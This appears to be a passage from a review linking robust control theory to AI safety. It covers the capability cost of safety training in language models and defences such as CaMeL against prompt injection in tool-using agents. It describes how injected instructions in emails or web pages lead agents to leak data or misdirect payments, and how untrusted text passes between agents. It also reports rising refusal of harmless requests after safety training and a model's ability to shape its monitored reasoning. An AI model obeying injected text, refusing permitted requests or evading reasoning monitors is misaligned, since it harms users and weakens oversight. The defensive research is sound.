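Ziemann and colleagues also give a family of stable plants for which the error grows as 4^d/√N, where d is the number of states and N the amount of data. Keeping the error constant would take 16 times as much data for each additional state. However, they also calculate that the lowest achievable cost in this family grows at least as 4^(d−2), so the error need not grow relative to the cost. Part of the difficulty comes from the plant itself and would remain with a perfect model. This objection does not apply to the stabilisation results, which concern only whether the learner finds a stabilising gain.

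Learning while controlling has a price of its own. Tsiamis and colleagues measure it by regret, here the learner's total cost minus that of the LQR controller for the true plant. After T steps, the worst-case regret in their class of plants is eventually at least

(2^((κ−1)/2)/(4√n)) √T,

where n is the number of states. The factor in front of √T is 29 for n = 20 and κ = 19, and about 20,700 for n = 40 and κ = 39. The example behind this bound is a chain of integrators, each adding up the output of the one before. It is hard for the opposite reason to the fading chain: any exploratory command grows enormously on its way through. *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) finds exponentially hard classes for learning from recorded data as well.

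In the May plenary lecture *Some Fundamental Limitations of Learning for Dynamics and Control*, Ozay (2026) argued that understanding of such limits lags behind the methods. The lecture covered stabilisation as well as possible limits on learning Koopman embeddings, which represent a nonlinear system as a linear one with more states. Engineers would like to use these embeddings to apply linear control theory to plants they know only from data.

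## What has safety training cost language models?

A language model is a learned agent whose output is text. Its developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. In safety training, they teach it to refuse harmful requests. They have no nominal model or uncertainty set to design from, so they measure the safety tax on standard tests called benchmarks. The first measurements on reasoning models showed large losses. Later methods have removed much of the loss, and nearly all of it on a few sets of tests.

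### The Safety Tax study

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in *Safety Tax*, using models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which other researchers had built from the ordinary model Qwen-32B-instruct. They measured capability on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME24 and MATH500, and a set of graduate-level science questions, GPQA. To measure safety, they asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and had a second model count the harmful answers.

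They then trained s1.1-32B separately on two datasets, going through each five times. Each dataset had 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled, every example has the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the thoughts are long and depend on the question.

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
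|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it made the model less accurate than Qwen was before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Neither result guarantees a limit on harmful answers to other questions. A rate of 0.8% means only that the model gave eight harmful answers to one set of 1,000 questions.

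Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, but they limit this claim to "the sequential training pipeline being considered", in which safety training follows reasoning training. They add that the result may not hold for reinforcement learning, since they trained only on fixed examples. They compared two datasets under one set of training settings and did not prove that a third dataset would do as badly.

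Their results on two other models also count against the word "unavoidable". SafeChain made LIMO32B less accurate without making it safer. Its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model of the same size answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly after training on SafeChain, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what this model would have written itself.

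### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Before safety training, they asked the model to restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewritten passage was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original. They then trained the model on the resulting examples with the same settings as before.

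They applied this to s1.1-7B, a smaller model related to Huang's, using the DirectRefusal examples. The reasoning column shows the average of four benchmarks, and the safety column shows the average of three.

| Training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| Original examples, all weights | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| Rewritten examples, all weights | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| Original examples, QLoRA | 58.0 | 38.3 |
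| Rewritten examples, QLoRA | 59.2 | 98.7 |

Rewriting the examples recovered 30 of the 39 points lost but lowered safety by 3 points. QLoRA, a lighter form of training, freezes the model's weights and adjusts only small matrices added to them. With rewritten examples, it made the model safe without reducing its average reasoning score. With the original examples, it left all three safety scores unchanged, so that run seems to have barely altered the model.

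Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to the distance between the examples and the model's usual output. In one of their tests, accuracy on MATH500 was 29.0% with no rewritten examples and 66.4% when all were rewritten. But rewriting also replaces one fixed thought with many different ones, and this variety may explain the gain. Rewriting gained 21 points on a dataset whose examples all follow a fixed three-step pattern, but only 3 points on STAR-1, whose examples reason from written safety policies.

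### Removing the harmful part of each update

Other methods keep the examples and change the training steps. Each step moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which a loss (a measure of error) rises fastest. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for its capability loss and (−0.6, 0.8) for its safety loss. If we subtract 0.01 times the safety gradient from the weights, the safety loss falls by 0.01 but the capability loss rises by 0.006. If we first remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along the capability gradient, (0, 0.8) remains. Subtracting 0.01 times this vector lowers the safety loss by 0.0064 and leaves the capability loss unchanged.

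In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for whole language models. They estimate the capability gradients from a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, and update the estimates every few steps because the gradients change as the weights move. They describe the method as a local approximation that does not guarantee any capability overall.

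Ordinary safety training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 44.8 to 95.5. It also lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9. With projection, the model scored 97.1 on StrongReject and 64.0 on IFEval. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell further with projection (from 73.5 to 70.6) than without it (to 72.1).

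The paper's summary figure is less informative. Projection raises the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, but this gain is the mean of ten relative changes, so tests with low starting scores dominate it. Most of the improvement comes from SimpleQA, a factual quiz on which the model got 3.3% right before safety training, 0.5% after ordinary training and 3.0% with projection.

Null-space constrained optimisation protects what each layer of the network computes, rather than a loss. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, run 1,000 questions on common sense, mathematics and programming through the model and collect a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

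(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. They therefore project each safety update onto the directions that the inputs do not use. In practice, the inputs use almost every direction at least a little, so Niu and colleagues count a direction as unused if its use falls below a small threshold.

The protection covers only the kinds of input in the sample. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 questions preserved more of the model's general ability but made the model less safe, because it left fewer directions for safety training.

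*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the thought, and giving useful advice. It removes part of the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient. The model also practises reasoning problems during safety training, which can hide a loss in reasoning ability, because the same practice without safety training might have raised its scores further.

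The method comes with a theorem that limits the total rise in the reasoning loss to

(L/2) Σ η²‖d‖²,

where η is the size of each step, d is its direction and L measures how sharply the loss curves. Smaller steps tighten the bound. But L is hard to determine for a network with billions of weights, and the theorem concerns the training loss on reasoning problems rather than the model's safety.

### Training fewer parts of the network

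Attention heads are small units, many in each layer, that determine which earlier words the model uses at each point. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, score every head before safety training. A head scores high if its safety and capability gradients conflict and switching it off harms general ability more than it affects refusals. They then train only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores.

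| Heads trained, Llama-3.1-8B | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 |

Training only the best quarter of the heads recovers 25 points, while training a random quarter recovers 21 and leaves the model slightly safer. Most of the damage to this model therefore came from training more heads than the safety gain required.

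### Does any method reach zero loss?

The next table gives average scores before and after safety training with each method, and the largest drop on any single general benchmark. For the null-space method, the safety score is the average share of harmful requests that the model did not answer harmfully. The benchmarks differ between methods, so the averages are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | Safety | General ability | Largest single drop |
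|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten examples, QLoRA | s1.1-7B | 38.3 → 98.7 | 57.8 → 59.2 | 0.6 |
| Null-space | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.3 → 96.8 | 58.9 → 59.1 | 0.04 |
| Null-space | Llama3-8B | 92.3 → 96.9 | 43.6 → 43.0 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal projection | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8 → 87.8 | 56.9 → 55.0 | 5.2 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 2.0 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 6.0 |
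| Lowest-scoring heads | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 → 92.6 | 66.1 → 61.3 | 10.2 |

The null-space method on Qwen2.5-7B comes closest to zero loss. Four of its seven general scores rose, and the other three fell by at most 0.04 points, well within the variation between runs. But that model was already fairly safe, so safety training had less to change than in Huang's experiment. In the SAVeR² results, some individual scores changed more than the averages. The 7-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of the problems in a programming benchmark, down from 39.8%, and the 671-billion-weight model's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

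Safety training also made models refuse more harmless requests, which the general benchmarks don't measure. The original 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7% of harmless requests across three tests. After SAVeR² training it refused 22.3%, even though the training included harmless requests to prevent this. When the training left them out, it refused 47.7%. Xie and colleagues found the same problem in s1.1-7B, which refused none of the harmless requests in one test before ordinary training on DirectRefusal and about half of them afterwards.

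Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) report in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that training of this kind also worsens calibration by making models overconfident. They averaged a model's weights from before and after the training. Some of the averaged models were more accurate than either original and regained much of the lost calibration. But averaging can undo some of the safety training. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, the StrongReject score fell from 95.5 to 73.4.

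If developers can remove a loss by changing the training examples or the training steps, that loss is not a fundamental limit. The remaining losses could be fundamental, but none of these experiments rules out a method that would avoid them.

### A change that improved both measures

OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. It had previously taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead grade the answer itself, with

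reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both factors lie between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.1 would earn 0.09. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety of 1 would earn about the same. A safe general overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 would earn 0.6, so the model learns to help as far as it safely can.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in this part of the training. Both models answered 2,000 real user requests related to illicit behaviour, and human reviewers compared the answers. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest. The new model also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers considered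 clearly unsafe.

OpenAI's automatic grader, which applied the company's own policy, rated the new model slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the new model's failures there tended to be less severe. The comparison shows that refusal training had reduced helpfulness for no gain in safety. But because it doesn't include a model without safety training, it doesn't measure the total loss of performance from safety training, or the effect on mathematics or programming.

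### Young's geometric frontier

To say how much of the loss is unavoidable, one needs a frontier. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives one from the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network encodes concepts as directions in the space of its internal values. At a given layer, the network represents an input as a list of numbers, or a vector. Let v be the direction in which safety increases and c the direction in which a capability increases, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. Safety training shifts the vector by δ, whose length can be at most B. The safety gain S is the component of δ along v, and the change in capability C is its component along c. For a given C, the largest possible S is

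S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²),

which traces part of an ellipse.

At α = 0 the formula gives S = C, so safety and capability rise together. They conflict only when the angle is larger than 90 degrees, and at 180 degrees every gain in one comes with an equal loss in the other. Young, however, describes an angle near zero as the hard case, where any safety gain reduces capability by nearly as much, which doesn't match the sign of cos α in the formula.

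The two-weight example above has the same geometry, with an angle of about 127 degrees, where cos α is −0.6 and sin α is 0.8. With B = 1, the frontier passes through these points:

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.2 | 0.90 |
| −0.4 | 0.97 |
| −0.6 | 1.00 |

Training for safety alone leads to the result in the last row and loses 0.6 of capability. Training that holds capability fixed still achieves 80% of the safety gain. Raising that share from 80% to 90% reduces capability by as much as raising it from 97% to 100%. Safety and capability can improve together, although they conflict.

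Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of v's projection onto the capability directions. With one capability this is cos² α, or 0.36 here. At 53 degrees the tax rate is the same, but the safest shift raises capability by 0.6. The tax rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether the shift raises or lowers capability, which depends on the sign of cos α.

Young also divides the tax into two parts. One part arises because a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts overlap by accident. If the directions are random, this part is about m/d for m unrelated capabilities in d dimensions, and it shrinks as networks grow. For 40 capabilities in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 1%. The other part comes from skills that safety and capability share. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation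 does. Young proposes to separate the two parts by measuring the tax on each task across models of increasing size, but has not run this test.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues tested a related theory in the opposite direction, asking how much safety a model loses when it learns new tasks. Their quadratic formula predicted the loss almost perfectly on 30 tasks with LLaMA-3-8B. The result suggests that local geometry can describe such changes well, but it does not give a value for Young's angle or confirm that each concept has a single direction.

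Under Young's assumptions the frontier is exact, and no shift of length B does better. But B is a limit the developer sets on how far training may change the model, and a large change may alter the directions that correspond to safety and capability. If either does not correspond to a fixed direction, the formula holds at most for small changes. The formula also describes the average shift over many inputs, as benchmark scores do. An attacker looks for an input on which the training failed, and Young expects safety against such attacks to reduce capability more.

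## What do provable defences cost language-model agents?

A language-model agent can use tools to read files, send messages or make payments for its user. In a prompt injection, outside data such as an email or a web page contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. An agent that obeys them may leak private data or pay the wrong person.

Safety training can make such mistakes rarer, but it can't guarantee that they won't happen. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which aims to provide a guarantee by enforcing rules in ordinary software around the model.

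### How CaMeL works

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and send him the time of a meeting. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a program for this task as its running example. CaMeL handles the task as follows.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message there.
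2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy inspects these records and allows or blocks the call.

If the policy accepts only recipients that the user chose, it blocks this message, because the address came from the quarantined model.

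### What the guarantee covers

The agent's actions always follow a program that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data may influence which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Tool calls also may not violate the policies. Both properties should hold whatever the outside text contains, so the uncertainty set is every text an untrusted source could return.

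CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, that the policies forbid the right things, and that the interpreter tracks every dependency between values. The last assumption does not always hold. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that a value can depend on a secret and still count as public, and that the loop that retries failed programs runs outside the tracking. The guarantee rests on an argument from the design, because no theorem shows that the interpreter enforces what it should. CaMeL's designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

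CaMeL does not guarantee that the agent completes the task or that the values it uses are correct. If a web page misleads the quarantined model about a hotel's rating, the program uses the wrong rating. If a user tells the agent to pay a bill as written, a record of where the bill came from cannot show whether someone has altered it. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as beyond the reach of any defence that tracks only information flow.

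### The price in tasks and tokens

Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the original evaluation of CaMeL found a "comparatively modest" loss of ordinary performance, but later studies found larger losses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using AgentDojo's 57 banking, messaging and travel tasks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary performance the most on four of the five models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with no attack present, first without CaMeL and then with it.

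| Model | All 57 tasks | Messaging (21 tasks) | Travel (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 → 26.3 | 76.2 → 28.6 | 65 → 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 → 52.6 | 95.2 → 42.9 | 70 → 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2 → 28.1 | 81.0 → 23.8 | 60 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 → 38.6 | 95.2 → 19.0 | 80 → 60 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2 → 40.4 | 95.2 → 23.8 | 55 → 55 |

The overall loss ranges from 25 to 51 points. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL, when run on all 97 tasks, solved 29 and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. The paper's own system, which lets the agent choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, solved 59 tasks but let a small share of attacks through.

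CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that models read and write and providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task needs 2.82 times the usual input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. For agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an overhead of 1.88 times, or 6.57 times when further models run extra checks. Those checks still missed some attacks.

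Much of this token use seems avoidable. *CapLite* (2026) describes a defence for small models that completed as many tasks under attack as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. None of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with 20 of 13,935 on CaMeL. But it did not recover any of the lost tasks.

### Which tasks does the agent lose?

An agent with CaMeL can fail because a policy blocks a step or because the planning model wrote a poor program. On the travel tasks, two of the models solved as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, so the design does not rule these tasks out, and the other models probably did worse mainly because they wrote poor programs. On the messaging tasks, every model's score fell by at least 47 points with CaMeL.

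Garby and colleagues separated the two causes by running CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its policies off and then on. With the policies off, CaMeL solved 67% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5, but it solved only 37.5% using either model with them on. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 points because there were so few tasks, but the drop was about the same for both models.

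Even with the policies off, CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 withstood 378 of 382 attacks, because the planning model never reads untrusted text. In this test, the policies stopped the remaining 1% of attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. A better reason to use them is to protect against attacks that the benchmark does not include.

A meaningful policy must block some tasks. When a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file determines who receives the money, which is what a payment policy exists to prevent. Better software cannot remove this conflict. TypeGuard, a separate system with comparable policies, solved 15 of the 21 messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL solved 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks involve data flows that "no secure policy would admit", and suggested asking the user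 to confirm such actions. This changes the system instead of the controller, as choosing different flows did for the distillation column, because the user then makes the decision.

Another option is to allow exceptions. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose planning model can mark particular values as trusted when it writes the program, before any outside data arrives. They call this endorsement.

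| Banking tasks solved | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | not tested | 37.5% |
| Randori, no endorsement | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| Randori, with endorsement | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Endorsement recovers 10 to 12 points but removes protection for the endorsed values. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs of Randori went wrong. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file. Without endorsement, the policy blocks that payment.

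Randori without endorsement still solved more tasks than CaMeL with its policies on. This may be because CaMeL is conservative, meaning its rules also block harmless steps. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and the margins of error overlap. Randori has a proof, checked by computer in the language Lean, that its interpreter tracks information correctly. At least in this comparison, the system with the stronger proof did not complete fewer tasks.

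The effect of planning ahead on performance is easier to isolate. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment in which several agents work together. Success fell by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by 13.4 on the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the data arrived. An ordinary agent adds the step, while CaMeL can only follow paths that the planning model foresaw. In other cases, a tool returned data for a nearby machine or period instead of the requested one, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

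Stronger models predict more of these situations, so this part of the loss in performance should shrink as models improve. But a better planning model won't let an agent complete tasks that the policy has to forbid.

### Do CaMeL's successors recover the lost tasks?

CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It translates the program into a diagram of its possible states, which a model checker then searches for any path that leads to a violation. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in a form the checker can use. The other six depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file.

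They compared the two systems on all 97 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both complete the task | 42 |
| Both run a program that fails | 22 |
| Both block the program | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT completes the task | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completes the task | 7 |

CaMeLoT completed 51 tasks and CaMeL 49, so advance checking recovered almost no tasks in this test. In actual use, a program has to pass both checks, which would leave 42 completed tasks on these figures. When a check fails, CaMeLoT's model checker returns the offending path, which the planning model can use to repair the program. This repair is CaMeLoT's main means of recovery, but Nikolaou and colleagues switched it off except where a program used an unsupported operation, so the results do not show how many tasks it would save.

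The clearer benefit is that the agent uses no further tokens on a program that a policy would later block. But the check can reject safe programs, because it treats every value as untrusted unless it can establish in advance that the value is trusted.

CaMeLoT also extends the guarantee to rules about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. In a test with seven unsafe programs, each written to break one rule, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

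CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent passes requests to another. Suppose an agent reads a web page and includes a summary of it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the request as coming from its user, so untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction, even though each agent runs CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, fixes this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping all tool output out of the instruction channel.

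On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered ordinary performance by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 on the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL therefore restores security with a small further loss of performance, but it doesn't recover any lost tasks.

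### Training for resistance instead

In the same test, GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. Training can therefore produce considerable resistance without a fixed plan or a policy.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, improved on an earlier training method, Meta-SecAlign. To preserve a model's abilities, Meta-SecAlign keeps its behaviour close to that of the original model on the same attacked input. But the original model is easily fooled by such inputs, so this also preserves some of the weakness. SecPO compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the clean input. The target is

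π_target(answer | attacked input) = π_original(answer | clean input),

where π is the probability that a model gives to an answer. A model that met this target exactly would behave as if the injected text were not there. SecPO also trains on much stronger attacks, which another model refines over up to 240 attempts per example.

| Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo | Tasks solved, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
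|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.7% | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 87.6% | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 90.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

SecPO avoids the drop in average performance that safety training has often caused. The model solved slightly more tasks than before, and its average over six other benchmarks stayed level, at 89.1% compared with 88.9%.

Meta-SecAlign looked nearly safe against the benchmark's fixed attacks, but it failed on most tasks when the attacker could adapt and try up to 800 times. Under the same conditions, SecPO failed on only 7 of the 80 tasks tested, but no theorem limits how often it would fail against a better attacker.

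Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can also work inside a system-level defence. In CaMeL, it could serve as the quarantined model, whose answers an injection can still corrupt.

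## Which control-theory predictions carry over to learned agents?

A control-theory theorem about how much performance a safety guarantee sacrifices applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. A language-model agent that pays bills or repairs software meets few of them. Nobody has equations for its environment, and its safety can seldom be measured by a single number. Researchers therefore disagree about how much of the theory applies to such agents.

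### Supporters and doubters

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier objects that much of this research only reports observations about specific models, which are hard to generalise. The paper divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware at the bottom to government policy at the top. Each layer would have its own controllers and behave predictably enough for the layer above to rely on it.

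In Perrier's simplest example, w is the list of a model's weights, and each training step subtracts an update u from it. Safety is a single score, y = c·w, where c lists the effect of each weight on the score. Perrier adds random noise to both equations and treats the choice of u as an LQR problem. To see what the example depends on, leave out the noise and choose u so that each step should close half the gap between y and its target. If the true effects are c′ instead of c, each step multiplies the gap by

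1 − ½ (c′·c)/(c·c).

When the fraction (c′·c)/(c·c) is 0.8, the gap shrinks to 60% of its size at each step, so the loop tolerates a moderate error in c. When the fraction is −0.2, the gap grows by 10% at each step. In a real model, c varies across questions and as the weights change, so a guarantee would require the fraction to be positive for every question throughout training. Perrier also proposes LQG for cases where the controller must estimate the state, although LQG designs have no guaranteed margins.

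Perrier says the main objection to the proposal is that methods that require seeing a system's inner workings are infeasible for AI. The paper responds by using stochastic control, which gives bounds that hold with high probability instead of absolute guarantees. The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, is more ambitious. It requires a model of the world, a precise safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification in that model. Critics of formal verification object that such a proof covers only the model, and they doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of a world with people in it. Aircraft engineers also have to trust that their models match reality, but the gap between model and reality is much smaller for them.

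Other supporters make more modest claims. Amo Alonso (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argues that AI systems are dynamical, from single computing units to layered networks, so the mathematics of dynamics should help improve them. *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning*, a NeurIPS talk, points out that a learner and its environment already form a feedback loop, as do learners that affect one another. Researchers can therefore look in these loops for the limits that all feedback systems share.

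Some trade-offs between safety and usefulness can be explained without control theory. Testing a model before release takes staff and computing time, and an agent that waits for a person's approval works more slowly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common way to think about such choices, in which a developer will give up only so much usefulness and picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. It notes that developers do not necessarily choose this way. The loss a developer is willing to accept may also be well above or below the loss that safety requires.

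In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) is sceptical of both AI research and control theory. Recht says that AI researchers build things first, patch faults later, and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable, while control theorists want the mathematics before anyone builds anything. The two fields share optimal control, the common foundation of LQR and reinforcement learning, but Recht finds little in it on which to base a philosophy of engineering. Recht concludes that robustness comes from engineering expertise and from years of simulation and pilot programmes. *The driver and the engineer* (2020) is more hopeful. It compares reinforcement learning to the driver in a racing team and robust control to the engineer, who do very different jobs and are both indispensable.

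Five of robust control theory's predictions directly concern how much performance a system gives up for guaranteed safety, and they differ considerably in how well they carry over to learned agents.

### Optimising the average secures no margin

Doyle's counterexample has a linear plant, a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise and a controller that does not measure every state. A language-model agent meets only the last of these conditions, because it observes only part of its environment. Its training also does not reach an exact optimum. Recht notes that finding the optimum for a problem with many steps and uncertain measurements is at best PSPACE-complete, which makes large problems intractable in practice, and at worst impossible for any algorithm.

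The prediction that training for high average reward does not always produce a robustness margin still carries over to learned agents, because one counterexample is enough to establish it. Doyle's plant, which is among the simplest tasks one could give a learned agent, provides that counterexample. When Venkataraman and Seiler trained a policy on it, the policy was nearly as fragile as the LQG design.

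None of this shows that a particular agent is fragile, so developers have to find that out separately. An average over a fixed set of attacks is a poor test, as Meta-SecAlign's failures against adaptive attacks showed. SecPO's resistance came from training on strong attacks, not from good average performance.

Recht also points out that PID controllers work on plants that engineers have described only loosely, whereas optimal control needs a precise description. People usually describe an agent's job loosely, so a method that depends on every detail of the objective is at a disadvantage.

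### The task sets the price

The entropy version of Bode's law also applies when a language model steers a physical machine. The law's term for unstable poles requires a linear plant, which a drone may approximate near hover.

Nobody has measured how fast an agent's errors grow in office work. Suppose an agent puts a wrong figure into a spreadsheet and later steps copy it, so the number of wrong cells doubles every 10 steps. If a reviewer checks the sheet every 30 steps, the error can grow eightfold before anyone corrects it. The factor e^(pτ) for a plant with a delay follows the same arithmetic.

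But unlike a pilot, the reviewer can pause the agent, read while the spreadsheet stays unchanged, and restore yesterday's copy if something has gone wrong. Safety then mostly takes extra time. Restoring a copy can't undo a payment that has already gone out, and pausing doesn't help in an environment that keeps moving while the agent waits, such as a financial market. If the control-theory account is right, safety should hinder agents most on these tasks, and somebody could test this by running the same agent on reversible and irreversible versions of one task.

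The available measurements support only the general claim that how much performance a safety guarantee sacrifices depends on the task. CaMeL reduced most models' performance far more on messaging tasks than on travel tasks. The difference depended on whether untrusted data had to determine an action, and growth and delay played no obvious part.

Predictions about observation are harder to judge. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing, so the reasoning serves as a sensor. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a stronger ability to control what it writes there than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. An engineer who doesn't know a sensor's error cannot compute a margin for the loop that uses it.

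### A larger uncertainty set costs more

Enlarging the uncertainty set can never improve the best achievable nominal performance. Any controller that is safe for every member of a large set is also safe for every member of any smaller set inside it, so the smaller set allows all the same controllers and perhaps some better ones. This argument needs very few assumptions and does not depend on linearity, so it applies to learned agents as well as to aircraft.

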